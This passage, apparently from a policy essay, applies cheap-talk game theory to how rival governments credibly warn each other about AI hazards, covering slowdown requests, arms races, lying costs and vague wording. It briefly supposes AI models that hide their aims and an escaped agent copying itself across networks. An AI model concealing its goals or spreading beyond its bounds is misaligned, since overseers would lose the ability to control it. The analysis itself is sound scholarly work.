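In the model, whether two states are honest with each other about a danger that can cross between them depends on how the danger affects the state sending the warning.

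A high s means that the sender suffers whether the receiver takes too little precaution or too much, so the sender wants the receiver to get it right. If the receiver disconnects too little, its hospitals fail and patients on both sides of the border may suffer. If it disconnects too much, it may cut cables, payment systems or supply chains that the sender also uses.

In the model, damage from the receiver's laxity alone raises r. The receiver stops adding precautions when another one would cost it more than it saves, and it has no reason to count the harm that the remaining danger does abroad, for example when the agent copies itself back into the sender's networks. The sender does count that harm, so it wants the receiver to take more precautions than the receiver would choose even with full information. This gives the sender a motive to exaggerate even if it bears the rival no ill will.

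Suppose a sender starts with a rivalry gain of r = 0.2 and a shared stake of s = 1, so it can report two grades. It then learns that the agent can spread, which raises its shared stake to 4. If its rivalry gain stays at 0.2, it can report four grades. If the gain rises to 0.8, the bias stays at 0.1 and the sender can still report only two. If the gain rises to 2, the sender can convey nothing, even though the shared stake has quadrupled. Spread makes warnings more informative only when it raises the shared stake proportionally more than the rivalry gain.

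The risk of spread can make a report more accurate when the sender would otherwise want a muted response. Suppose a government fears blame for its own escaped agent, so that r = −0.2, and the risk of the agent's return adds 0.2. The motives cancel, and the government has no reason to understate or exaggerate the hazard. Spread is therefore more likely to improve confessions than accusations, although a large enough risk of return would make the confessing government exaggerate.

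In practice the harm from spread probably grows with severity, so the bias probably does too. *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026), a paper about electricity, uses results on biases that change in this way. If the sender wants more precaution than the receiver at every severity, only finitely many messages are possible. If it wants less precaution than the receiver for slight dangers and more for severe ones, there are equilibria with any number of messages. A government that plays down small accidents to avoid blame, but badly wants help with large ones, fits the second case. Each message then covers a range of severities, and the ranges get wider the further they are from the severity at which both sides want the same precaution.

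Officials who hear that "we are all at risk" should ask what the rival sending the warning would lose if they overreacted. If the rival would lose nothing, the shared danger mainly gives it a reason to exaggerate.

### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experiments support the main prediction and contradict some of the details. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) had people play sender and receiver and found that less information got through as the two sides' interests moved apart. But the senders consistently told more of the truth than any equilibrium allows, a pattern known as overcommunication. Average payoffs were still very close to those in the most informative equilibrium, which suggests that receivers did not make full use of the extra information.

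*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* sums up 25 years of such experiments in much the same way. Messages carry less information as interests diverge, but there is little or no evidence that people divide the scale into the predicted ranges. Senders tend to add some amount to the true figure, and a receiver who knows this can subtract it. The paper points out that this behaviour is strategically unstable. Once the receiver subtracts 10 systems from every report, for example, a sender gains by adding 20.

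Large language models do the same. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight of them the role of sender, told each the true value and its own bias, and collected nearly 40,000 messages. The models mostly reported the true value plus their bias. Their messages carried between 1.8 and 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff rather than to be honest made almost no difference.

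This experiment is weak evidence that an AI system would be honest in a real dispute. The receiver was a statistical program that had learned how the models' messages related to the truth, and being vague with such a receiver only hurt the sender. As the paper acknowledges, the experiment doesn't show what the models would do when vagueness helps the sender. When told how many ranges the equilibrium contains, the strongest model stated a correct range in 84–99% of its messages, so it could at least produce the strategic answer on request.

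Governments may be less honest than the people in these experiments. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Taiwanese subjects revealed more than the equilibrium predicts in a game with five possible states of the world, but came closer to it in a simpler version with three. If some of their honesty came from not having worked out how to deceive, a foreign ministry with specialists and time to plan will probably be less honest. Officials planning a channel should treat the equilibrium as the safer forecast and not count on any additional honesty.

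Cheap-talk threats have had an effect even where theory predicts none. *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) reports an experiment in which a player called the defender met eight challengers in turn. Each challenger chose whether to enter the defender's territory, and the defender then fought or gave way. One defender in three was strong and preferred to fight, while the others would lose by fighting. In the second half of the experiment, the defender could first send each challenger a private message saying whether it would fight. In theory, every defender should threaten to fight and every challenger should ignore the threat.

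Without messages, 83% of first challengers entered, compared with 38% after a threat. The effect was smaller against the second challenger and disappeared after that, because later challengers could see how the defender had behaved. Tingley and Walter suggest that an early threat may have shown that the defender understood the game. They also consider that some people may dislike lying or like to be consistent.

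The result is encouraging for the first call on a new channel, when neither government has a record there. But every subject played without messages first and with messages later, so practice may explain part of the drop. The evidence that threats also made defenders fight more often is weaker, because it rests on 16 people and a difference of that size would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Threats also differ from hazard warnings in that a defender can carry out a threat by deciding to fight, whereas a government cannot make a false report of an escaped agent true by standing by it.

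### Where the model is too simple

Most alarms turn out to be slight and a few are disastrous, so a uniform distribution of severities is unrealistic. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2020) covers a broad family of distributions without very heavy tails. On a scale that starts at zero and has no upper limit, such as money lost, a sender that wants a strong response can inform the receiver only if its bias is less than half the average severity. The uniform case gives the same limit, since the average there is 0.5 and the bias must be below 0.25. If the average is only 0.1, the bias must be below 0.05, and with s = 1 the rivalry gain must be below 0.1 instead of 0.5. Exaggerators therefore have more trouble warning about hazards that are usually slight. For a sender that wants a muted response, there is no limit to the number of possible grades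 on such a scale.

More grades can also increase the receiver's expected loss when the distribution of severity is lumpy. In an example from Kazıklı and colleagues, the severity is 0 in 80% of cases and 2, 4, 6 or 8 in 5% of cases each, and the sender wants a precaution 0.9 below the severity. The receiver's expected loss is 0.59 in an equilibrium with two grades and 0.90 in one with three. The three-grade equilibrium separates 6 from 8 but puts 4 in the same grade as no danger. Many real alarm systems have roughly this pattern, with long quiet periods and an occasional emergency, so a receiver shouldn't assume that more grades are always better.

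The model has a single dimension, but a real warning covers several things at once, including which systems are in danger and who is responsible. Kazıklı and colleagues note that equilibria need not consist of ranges when the sender knows more than one quantity. The extra dimensions can help the receiver. A sender that gains equally from every system that goes offline has a motive to exaggerate how many should be disconnected, but no motive to lie about which are most at risk. The receiver could then trust the order of the callers' list more than its length.

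A real receiver has to guess the sender's bias, b. Suppose it believes that b = 0.1, and so disconnects 15 systems after "minor" and 65 after "serious". If the true bias is 0.2, the sender starts saying "serious" at a severity of 0.2 instead of 0.3. The receiver's expected loss rises from 0.031 to 0.046, still well below the 0.083 it would suffer by ignoring the call. Listening becomes worse than ignoring only when the true bias exceeds about 0.34, more than three times the receiver's estimate. A rough idea of the sender's motives is enough in this case, but a receiver that mistakes a determined exaggerator for a mild one would do better to ignore the call.

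Cheap-talk models assume no penalty for lying, but governments may face one when a statement later proves literally false, even if it is only embarrassment. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, a very small penalty can lead to almost complete disclosure. The sender hugely inflates its figures, and the receiver corrects for the inflation and recovers the truth. They warn against taking this extreme case literally, since the sender's penalties would grow without limit and it would probably refuse to communicate at all. The result also requires a scale with no upper end. If warnings have a top grade, a sender facing the worst hazards has no room to exaggerate further, so the worst dangers may all receive the same label.

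Governments that expect to exchange many warnings can reward honesty over time. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) analyses the same game, again with a uniform distribution, when very patient players repeat it. However large the bias, the receiver's loss can stay at about 0.017 or below, compared with 0.083 under babbling. The payoffs are those of a bargain in which the sender reports truthfully and the receiver moves part of the way towards the precaution the sender wants. Rivals in a crisis may not be that patient. Emergencies serious enough to test the bargain are also rare, and a government that expects one catastrophic incident in its lifetime has little prospect of being rewarded later for honesty.

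The calculation gives the largest number of grades the two sides could use, but they may use fewer. If four grades are possible, there are also equilibria with three and with two, as well as a babbling equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel show that both sides gain from the most informative equilibrium, so both have a reason to aim for it, but they may not reach it.

Two governments can start with a scale agreed in advance, although its meaning will shift with use. Suppose they agree that "serious" means a severity above 0.5, and that the sender's bias is 0.1. The receiver disconnects 25 systems after "minor" and 75 after "serious". The sender then starts saying "serious" from 0.4 upwards, because that serves it better. When the receiver notices, it lowers its responses to 20 and 70, and the sender's boundary moves to 0.35. The adjustments get smaller each time, and the boundary settles at 0.3.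 If the bias is 0.25 instead, the boundary falls to 0.25, then 0.125, and keeps halving until the sender calls almost everything serious and the receiver ignores the warnings.

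## Warnings that ask a rival to slow its AI program

In the standard model, a sender that exaggerates still loses something if its rival badly overreacts. That may not be true when the sender is urging its rival to slow its AI program. A state racing to build more powerful AI gains from any delay in its rival's program, and it may not consider any delay too long.

Suppose Washington tells Beijing that a new training method produces models that hide their aims, and asks Chinese companies to stop using it. Washington knows whether the method is dangerous, but Beijing doesn't. Beijing can slow down or carry on. Washington gains g from a Chinese slowdown, because its own companies pull further ahead. If the danger is real, the slowdown also spares Washington a loss of L, its share of the damage from an accident.

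With the invented values g = 3 and L = 10, a warning that Beijing acts on is worth 13 to Washington if the danger is real and 3 if it isn't, while silence is worth nothing either way. Washington therefore warns Beijing regardless of what it knows, just as Sally claimed high ability regardless of her actual ability. If Beijing put the chance of danger at 10% before the warning, it should still put it at 10% afterwards.

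A larger shared loss doesn't make the warning more credible. If L were 1,000, Washington would strongly want to warn of a real danger, but it would still gain 3 from a false alarm. In the earlier calculation, a larger shared stake made warnings more precise because overreaction also hurt the sender more. Here an unnecessary Chinese slowdown doesn't hurt Washington. The same holds when Beijing warns Washington.

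### Making the sender slow down too

Now suppose that a warning binds the sender to the same slowdown it asks for, at a cost of c = 5. If the danger is real, a warning is worth 3 + 10 − 5 = 8, so the sender gives it. If there is no danger, a warning is worth 3 − 5 = −2, so the sender stays silent. More generally, warnings are truthful when

g < c < g + L

which here means a cost between 3 and 13.

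| Cost of the sender's own slowdown | Value of warning if the danger is real | Value of warning if it isn't | What the sender does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 3 | Always warns |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | Always warns |
| 5 | 8 | −2 | Warns only of real danger |
| 14 | −1 | −11 | Never warns |

Because it binds the sender, such a warning is no longer cheap talk.

A real government would seldom be certain of the danger. If it thinks the danger is real with probability p, it gains from warning when g + pL exceeds c, that is, when p is above (c − g)/L. With the figures above, this threshold is 20%. If the pause hurt the sender more, say c = 8, it would warn only when it thought the danger at least 50% likely. Governments that negotiate the length of a joint pause are therefore also deciding how sure a sender must be before it warns. A government will report weak suspicions if the pause is short, but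 will stay quiet about dangers it thinks quite likely if the pause is very long.

The condition may fail for the country that is behind. It might gain 6 from a pause by the leader and lose only 5 from its own, in which case it would warn of dangers that don't exist. The leader, by contrast, may keep quiet about a real danger because its companies would lose too much from a pause. If each side would gain from a joint pause even without any danger, neither side learns anything from a warning, as before. But the two governments could then agree to pause without one, provided each could see that the other was keeping to the agreement.

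The timing of the sender's obligation also matters. Suppose that only a slowdown by both sides prevents the accident, and that the sender must slow down even if its rival ignores the warning. If the warning is ignored, the sender loses 5 and gains nothing, so it will warn of a real danger only if it thinks the chance of being believed is above 5/13, or about 38%. If the sender must slow down only when its rival does, it loses nothing when a warning is ignored, and a false warning that succeeds still leaves it worse off by 2. This second rule is better for rivals who start out distrusting each other.

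The rival must also want to slow down. Once the sender has slowed, a rival that stands to lose the same amounts as the sender would give up 5 to avoid a loss of 10, so it would slow too. If the accident would mostly hurt the sender's country, the rival would believe the warning but carry on with its program.

### Aumann's objection

These results assume that the sender actually slows down. If it can warn and secretly keep racing without slowing at all, a false alarm is again worth the full 3. A false alarm benefits the sender whenever it loses less than 3 from its own slowdown, so a government that could secretly continue more than 40% of the work it had promised to stop would have a reason to lie. To remove that reason, inspectors must ensure that at least 60% of the promised slowdown happens, which they can do without finding every hidden training run.

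The game theorist Robert Aumann made the underlying argument in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In his example, recast as an AI race, each side gets 9 if both slow down and 7 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the racer gets 8. Both do best by slowing down together, and neither would then want to break the agreement. But a side that intends to race also prefers its rival to slow down, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. So each side will promise to slow down whether or not it intends to. Aumann concluded that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

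A *stag hunt* is a game in which each side wants to cooperate only if it expects the other to. The slowdown example becomes one when the danger is real and only a joint slowdown prevents the accident. A government that then expects its rival to slow down will want to do the same, because its payoff is 8 if it slows down and 3 if it races on.

Farrell and Rabin took Aumann's argument seriously but suspected that talk would work anyway, because a player who expects to be believed has good reason to keep its word. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this on 252 people in Barcelona. One player in each pair wrote down their intended move, and then both moved. In stag hunts, senders announced the cooperative move 95% of the time, and both players cooperated in 86% of rounds, compared with 13% to 21% without messages.

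The messages failed in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Senders still promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept only about 12% of those promises, and receivers mostly ignored them. Messages in the stag hunt also lost much of their effect when senders had to choose their move before writing, as Farrell had predicted. A player who has already chosen knows whether its promise is true, while making a promise before choosing may help persuade the player to keep it.

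Other evidence is less encouraging. Charness describes an experiment by Clark and colleagues in which both players sent messages before playing a stag hunt with Aumann's structure. Players announced the cooperative move 81% of the time but made it only 42% of the time. Without messages, players made the cooperative move 19% of the time.

A government that asks for a slowdown after paying for its own next large training run resembles a sender who chooses an action before sending a message. The receiver should ask what the sender has already decided and watch what it does. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compares messages with a record of the other player's previous moves, and finds that the record works better in games where the players' interests give them no reason to believe each other's messages.

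### Whether talk can stop an arms race

Formal models of arms races differ on whether talk can help because they use different assumptions about what the two sides don't know.

Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, prove a formal version of Aumann's objection. In their main example, two firms decide whether to invest. Investing costs a firm either 90 or 110, and it returns 100 only if both firms invest. Both firms know that the second firm's cost is 90. The first firm's cost is 90 with probability 4/5, and only the first firm knows its actual cost. Without talk, the second firm won't invest, because it would gain 10 with probability 4/5 and lose 90 with probability 1/5, an expected loss of 10.

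Whether talk helps depends on the *spillover*, the effect of one firm's investment on the other firm, regardless of whether the other firm invests. If the spillover is −1, a high-cost firm doesn't want its partner to invest, so it admits its high cost and talk works. If the spillover is +1, a high-cost firm still wants its partner to invest, so it claims to have a low cost and talk fails. Raising the spillover from −1 to +1 therefore makes joint investment more attractive to both firms but prevents them from achieving it.

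In the AI case, the gain g from a rival's slowdown is a positive spillover. Baliga and Morris prove that if the receiver has only two options and every type of sender prefers the same one, no message can inform the receiver in any equilibrium. Every sender would choose whichever message made a slowdown more likely. Their proof uses only the sender's payoffs, so it also covers a sender that knows about a hazard rather than about its own costs.

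Baliga and Morris show with counterexamples that the theorem is narrow. Talk can convey information when the receiver has more than two options, when the two sides' private information is related, or when both sides talk. Baliga and Morris describe communication as very fragile when it depends on the receiver having more than two options. A rival asked to slow its AI program usually has more than two options, and both governments can talk, so the theorem doesn't rule out useful messages in practice.

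Baliga and Sjöström give the most hopeful result in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). In their model, two governments simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building but not the other's. Almost all governments prefer that neither side build, but they will build if they expect the other to, because being unarmed against an armed rival is the worst outcome. A few have such low costs that they build regardless.

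The few governments that would build whatever their rival does can be enough to start a race. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government's cost of building is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, that facing an armed rival while unarmed is a loss of 12, and that having the only new weapons is a gain of 0.1. Then 1% of governments build regardless. Because of that 1% risk, governments with slightly higher costs build too, which raises the share to 2.2%. The higher risk leads still others to build, so the share rises to 3.6%, then 5.3%, and eventually 100%, even though nearly all governments would have preferred that nobody build.

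Talk can stop this process. Before deciding whether to build, each government declares itself a dove or a hawk. Governments with high costs of building say "dove" and mean it. Those that will build regardless also say "dove", to keep the other side unarmed. Governments in between say "hawk". If both say "hawk", neither builds. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the sincere ones refrain and the insincere ones build.

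The governments in the middle say "hawk" because they care most about knowing what the other side will do, and that message removes all doubt. Since they don't say "dove", nearly all the governments that do are peaceful, and fear no longer spreads from one cost level to the next. As governments that build regardless become rarer, the probability of an arms race falls towards zero.

Baliga and Sjöström compare these strategies with historical ones, treating Britain's approach to Germany in 1912 as sincere dovishness, Hitler's 1935 naval agreement as insincere dovishness, and Reagan's early speeches about the Soviet Union as hawkishness that didn't prevent later arms control. These cases illustrate the strategies but don't show that governments played this equilibrium. Two rivals seem unlikely to independently take a pair of hostile declarations as a promise of peace. Baliga and Sjöström prove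 that under the more natural arrangement, in which peaceful governments say "dove" and tougher ones say "hawk", a race is certain whatever either side says.

The hopeful result assumes that each government's costs are private and unrelated to the other's, and that governments that would race whatever their rival does are rare. The second assumption may not hold for AI if a small lead can grow into a large one. A government that expected this would want to race even against a rival that had stopped, and talk would be of little use.

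Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, change the first assumption. In their model, both governments are unsure about the same quantity, how much an attacker gains by moving first, and each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of it. If the advantage is large, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is small, they are in a stag hunt.

Even a tiny error can prevent cooperation. A government may be certain that it is in a stag hunt and that its rival knows this, but not that the rival knows that it knows. Doubts at some level of this chain always lead back to a government that would defect. If cooperating is risky enough, a government one step further along defects because that one might, and so on until nobody cooperates. In the slowdown example with a real danger, a government should slow down only if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above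 c/L, here exactly 50%. In two of Acharya and Ramsay's three versions, cooperation unravels when the required chance is above half. By the same reasoning, a slightly smaller danger would push the required chance above half and prevent cooperation. Raising the loss L to 20 would lower the required chance to 25%, and the argument would no longer apply.

Acharya and Ramsay then let the governments talk. In one version, no exchange of messages helps. In the other two, talk fails when only one side speaks and has a finite number of messages. It also fails when each side has two messages and a government would lose little by breaking off mutual cooperation. They leave open whether richer communication could work. They attribute the contrast with Baliga and Sjöström to how costs vary. When costs are private, some governments care more about coordinating and others more about keeping the rival unarmed,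 so they choose different messages. That difference is missing when both sides doubt the same fact, so every government wants to send the more reassuring message.

Acharya and Ramsay's model fits a dispute about what AI can do, such as whether a lead would bring a decisive military advantage, because both governments study the same technology and neither can be sure. Baliga and Sjöström's model fits a dispute about what a particular leader wants. Washington and Beijing are probably unsure about both, which is a reason to expect less from talk than Baliga and Sjöström's model predicts. But officials don't reason through endless levels of belief about each other's beliefs, and Acharya and Ramsay treat that chain as a metaphor for leaders' fears and suspicions. The complete failure of cooperation in their model is therefore better read as a limiting case than as a forecast.

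### Promising not to exploit the lead

A rival asked to slow down will want to know what the sender would do with the advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They worry that a government expecting such a threat might start a preventive war before the AI existed. They don't propose a slowdown, but a rival that fears the sender's future power is more likely to see a request to slow down as part of an attempt to gain that power.

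A public promise can help if breaking it would hurt the government, for example because voters or allies would punish it. Patell and Guest doubt that this is enough. The harm has to exceed what even an aggressive government would gain by breaking the promise, and overwhelming superiority might be an enormous gain. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited.

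Powerful AI could also change both sides of this calculation. A penalty that looks severe today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. In the slowdown model, if the gain g rose from 3 to 6 while the penalty c stayed at 5, a sender that had been honest would start raising false alarms. Intentions can change too, because governments change and people with more power may want different things, so a rival that fully trusted the current president could still reasonably fear the next one.

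Some uncertainty makes reassurance easier. A rival may doubt that AI can bring decisive superiority, that the United States will achieve it first, or that the United States would use it aggressively. It may also expect to catch up. In any of these cases, a promise can make preventive war less attractive without being completely convincing or permanent. Patell and Guest also discuss actions that would make aggression difficult or impossible, which would reassure a rival even if it didn't trust anyone's intentions. They acknowledge that some of these actions depend on technology that doesn't exist.

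### Why Washington and Beijing distrust each other's requests

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, has said that Beijing sees proposed limits on AI as a trap. This is an American account of Chinese thinking, but the suspicion makes sense in the two-state model. Patell and Guest say that the United States has several advantages in AI development. A limit that froze both countries' progress would preserve those advantages, so Washington might want one even if AI were not dangerous. A Chinese official would have to ask how much the limit would hurt American companies, and whether China could observe that harm.

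Private companies complicate the problem. Patell and Guest cite Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Beijing sees American companies this way, it may take an executive's call for a slowdown as a message from Washington. If any company keeps training AI models, Beijing may also take that as proof that Washington didn't mean what it said.

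American warnings about Chinese models raise a similar question about motive. In autumn 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent spoke about the risks of China's open models. Beijing can test a specific claim about what one of these models can do, but it can't test whether Washington is motivated by safety or commerce. Most leading American models are closed, so restrictions on open models would burden Chinese developers more. A request for such restrictions would be easier to believe if it came with equally burdensome limits on American companies, including those with closed models.

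### Nuclear winter

Warnings about nuclear winter in the 1980s also came with demands that would have slowed an arms race. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three other American scientists predicted in *Science* that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and chill whole continents after a nuclear war. Sagan argued that both superpowers should cut their arsenals deeply. Later studies, including work by Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, predicted milder cooling, and scientists still disagree about how severe it would be.

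Some accounts say that Moscow promoted the idea of nuclear winter to strengthen Western opposition to new American missiles in Europe. Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, made this claim in Pete Earley's book *Comrade J* (2008). The claim is contested. It relies heavily on his word, and American scientists conducted the 1983 nuclear winter study and published their methods.

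Even if Tretyakov was right about the Soviet motive, the forecast could still have been true. Cuts by both sides would have required some sacrifice from Moscow, as in the version of the model where the sender must slow down too. A campaign aimed only at Western voters would have required very little, and Moscow would have had reason to run one whether or not it believed the science. Soviet enthusiasm for the theory would therefore have been no evidence about the climate, but Western officials could have their own scientists repeat the published calculations.

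## Deciding how precise a warning should be

The callers in the hospital case could say that 58 of the rival's systems are in danger, that the danger is serious, or only that something has gone wrong. They may be vague because they are unsure of the facts, expect the rival to disbelieve an exact figure, want to protect a source or hide a weakness, or want to mislead the rival without telling an outright lie.

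| Reason for vagueness | How it tends to show in the wording | What the receiver can ask |
|---|---|---|
| The sender is unsure | A range with both ends stated, and doubts about good news as well as bad | What have you seen so far, and what would narrow the range? |
| The rival would not believe an exact figure | A few fixed grades, used in the same way each time | What would have made you choose the next grade up or down? |
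| Detail would expose a source or a weakness | Exact about some facts, silent about how the sender knows them | Which of these facts can we check without knowing your source? |
| The sender wants to mislead | Statements that are literally true but all lean one way | What is your best single estimate, and where have you not looked? |

These signs are rules of thumb, and a sender that wants to mislead can imitate the other three. The questions help because an honest sender can usually answer them. A government protecting a source can still give its best estimate of the danger, and an unsure government can say where it has looked. A government that wants to mislead has to tell the truth, lie outright or refuse to answer.

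OpenAI's premature assurance about credentials in its first email to Australia shows why such questions matter. A company can truthfully say it has "no evidence" after a thorough search or after hardly any search. Services Australia could have asked which records OpenAI had examined.

### Why a grade can be more believable than a figure

With a bias of 0.1, the callers can credibly report only whether the severity is above or below 0.3, as calculated earlier. If they gave exact figures, they would exaggerate, the other side would discount the figures, and they would then exaggerate more. They would not falsely report "serious", because that would bring a stronger response than they want.

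Even if callers give exact figures, the receiver can sort them into the two credible grades. It disconnects 15 systems after any figure below 30 and 65 after any figure above 30. Callers who say 41, 58 or 93 all get the same response, so the receiver learns no more from the exact figure than from the word "serious".

An exact figure can also damage the sender's reputation. If the callers say 58 and the logs later show 44, the rival may conclude that they lied, whereas "serious" would have been true of either number. But this risk can make exact figures more informative, because a sender that expects a false figure to be discovered has a reason to keep its figure close to the truth.

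### When a lie costs something

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) extends Crawford and Sobel's model by making the sender worse off the further its claim is from the truth. The sender may face a later audit, have to falsify records or dislike lying. The chance that a naive receiver will take the claim literally has a similar effect, because a wild exaggeration could then produce a stronger response than even the sender wants.

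In Kartik's main example, the cost is k times the square of the gap. With k = 1 and a shared stake of 1, overstating the danger by 20 systems costs the sender as much as a precaution that is wrong by 20 systems. The sender exaggerates until a slightly bigger claim would cost it more than it would gain from the stronger response. Its claim m at severity θ then satisfies

m − θ = (b/k)(1 − e^(−km/b))

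When the penalty for lying is large compared with the bias, the exaggeration is close to b/k, except for very small claims. The table shows the results of Kartik's formulas for callers with a bias of 0.1.

| Cost of lying k | Claim when 30 systems are in danger | Cases in which the sender claims all 100 | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 62 or more in danger | 0.004 |
| 1 | 40 | 86 or more in danger | 0.0002 |

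With no penalty for lying, the expected loss was 0.031. Even a modest penalty makes claims much more informative, although every claim between the extremes is false. As in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, the receiver can correct for the exaggeration, except near the top of the scale. A sender with a bias of 0.25 can convey nothing by cheap talk, but in the equilibria Kartik studies, any penalty for lying makes its claims informative.

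Honest senders do badly in this equilibrium. If k = 1 and a sender truthfully says that 30 systems are in danger, the rival disconnects only about 20 because it assumes the sender is exaggerating. The receiver also needs a rough idea of k, which measures how much a lie would hurt the sender. A claim of 61 means 30 systems if k = 0.25 and 51 if k = 1.

The best level of precision depends on whether the receiver can check the claim later. If the callers say, "The agent opened patient records at two of your hospitals at 2:10 p.m.," the hospitals can disprove it within days, so the callers have a reason to get it right. They risk much less by predicting that 58 systems will fail, because the prediction is hard to test once the rival has disconnected those systems. The callers do better to be exact about the records and give only a broad grade for the forecast.

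### Vague words instead of lies

Kartik also considers senders that can state a range. "Between 30 and 60" counts as true if the severity is anywhere in that range. When the sender always wants more alarm, the receiver can treat the range as a claim of 30, its lowest value, since a sender with something worse to report would have said so. The sender then gains nothing by being vague. If the sender wants a muted response, the receiver can treat the range as a claim of its highest value for the same reason.

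This rule would be unfair to a sender that is honestly unsure. If its technicians think any number from 30 to 60 is equally likely, the best precaution is to disconnect 45 systems. Kartik's model leaves this case out because its sender knows the exact severity. An unsure sender should therefore explain why it cannot narrow the range.

People in experiments are much less sceptical of vague messages than Kartik's receiver is. Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010), in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, had a leader and a follower decide whether to contribute to a joint project. Only the leader knew whether the project's value was low, middle or high. If the value was high, each player gained by contributing, regardless of what the other did, and if it was low, neither player gained by contributing. At the middle value, each earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did, but a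 follower who let the leader contribute alone earned 100. The leader therefore wanted the follower to think that a middle value was high.

The game had three versions, each played by 32 people for 21 rounds. One had no messages, one allowed only exact messages, and one also let leaders name several values or send a blank message.

| Leader's message when the value was middle | Only exact messages allowed | Vague messages also allowed |
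|---|---|---|
| "High" (false) | 63% | 28% |
| "Middle" (true) | 28% | 28% |
| "Low" (false) | 8% | 4% |
| Vague or blank | – | 40% |

Vague messages mostly replaced lies and left the share of exact truths unchanged. But leaders with a high value said so exactly in 78% of cases, so a vague message was a sign that the value was probably not high.

Followers seemed to miss this. After a leader contributed and said "middle or high", the follower contributed 71% of the time, compared with 87% after "high". Serra-Garcia and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two rates, although a follower who understood the pattern would have kept the money after "middle or high". The 71% figure is imprecise because leaders contributed and sent that message in only about 15 rounds. After a blank message, contributing was about as good as not contributing. A follower who contributed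 at the middle value lost only 10 points, and a government with more at stake might be more careful.

*Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) reports a larger experiment with a similar result. It paired 500 senders with 500 receivers, who had to guess the chance of drawing a red ball from a box. Each sender knew the chance. In the main version, senders wrote one message with a number and another with a word such as "probable", then chose which they preferred to send. Senders who were paid for the receiver's accuracy preferred the word 14% of the time. The share was 25 percentage points higher among senders paid to push the guess up or down. In a second study, academic researchers described their findings to government policymakers, and a reward for making the effects look large raised the use of words by 29 percentage points.

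Ranges had much the same appeal to senders as words. In another version of the first study, senders chose between a number and a range ten points wide, and an incentive to persuade raised their use of ranges by 30 percentage points. Receivers guessed about 23 points higher when their sender was paid for high guesses than when the sender was paid for low ones. They corrected too little for this incentive even when they knew how the sender was paid.

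Senders were more honest with numbers than with words. About three-quarters of those with a reason to slant their message still gave a number no more than three points from the truth in their own favor. Many people who will shade a word are reluctant to falsify a number, so the second question in the last row of the table of reasons is worth pairing with a request for a figure. A foreign ministry may be less reluctant than a volunteer in an online experiment, so its number still needs discounting.

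The receiver can also compare how precise the sender is on different points. If the sender can say exactly how many hospitals the agent has entered but becomes vague when asked whose agent it is, the sender probably has a reason other than uncertainty for being vague.

### Ranking two dangers

A sender that wants to raise alarm about every danger can still credibly say which of two is worse. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, gives the example of a news network that attracts a bigger audience by exaggerating either of two political scandals. If it plays up one, its audience takes the other less seriously.

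The same reasoning works for two AI hazards. Suppose an AI agent is loose in the receiver's hospital networks, and an AI system has found a flaw in the software that runs the receiver's power stations. The severity of each hazard is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and is independent of the other. The sender knows both severities and gains equally from each unit of precaution against either hazard. Without a message, the receiver estimates both severities at 0.5.

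If the sender truthfully says that the agent is worse, the receiver raises its estimate for the agent to 2/3 and lowers its estimate for the flaw to 1/3. If the sender says that the flaw is worse, the receiver reverses the estimates. The two estimates add up to 1 either way, so the sender gains nothing by lying about the order. The receiver's expected loss on each hazard falls by a third, from 0.083 to 0.056. The ranking works however strongly the sender wants to cause alarm, even if it has no shared stake. An equal shared stake in both hazards gives the sender a reason to rank them correctly.

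A plain ranking fails if the sender cares much more about one hazard. If it gains four times as much from precautions against the agent as from precautions against the flaw, perhaps because those precautions would also take the rival's AI data centres offline, it will always say that the agent is worse. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that some credible comparison still exists, but it needs a different dividing line between the two messages. In this example, the sender can credibly emphasise the flaw when the flaw's severity is above 0.32 plus 0.36 times the agent's severity, and emphasise the agent otherwise.

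| Sender's gain from precautions | What the sender plays up | Receiver's estimate for the agent | Receiver's estimate for the flaw | Sender's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for both hazards | The agent | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Equal for both hazards | The flaw | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 4 for the agent, 1 for the flaw | The agent | 0.56 | 0.26 | 2.5 |
| 4 for the agent, 1 for the flaw | The flaw | 0.44 | 0.74 | 2.5 |

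When the sender stresses one of two hazards, the receiver hardly raises its estimate of that hazard if the sender is known to favour it, but raises it a lot if the sender is known to favour the other. To interpret the sender's comparison correctly, the receiver needs to know roughly how much more the sender gains from one precaution than from the other.

Comparison can also work when the sender wants alarm about one danger and calm about another. A government might want its rival to fear the rival's own open-weight model but not a model that has leaked from the government's laboratories. If the two motives are equally strong, the government can credibly say that the combined danger is above or below average. Warning about the rival's model then also raises concern about the leaked one, so the government gains nothing from a false warning.

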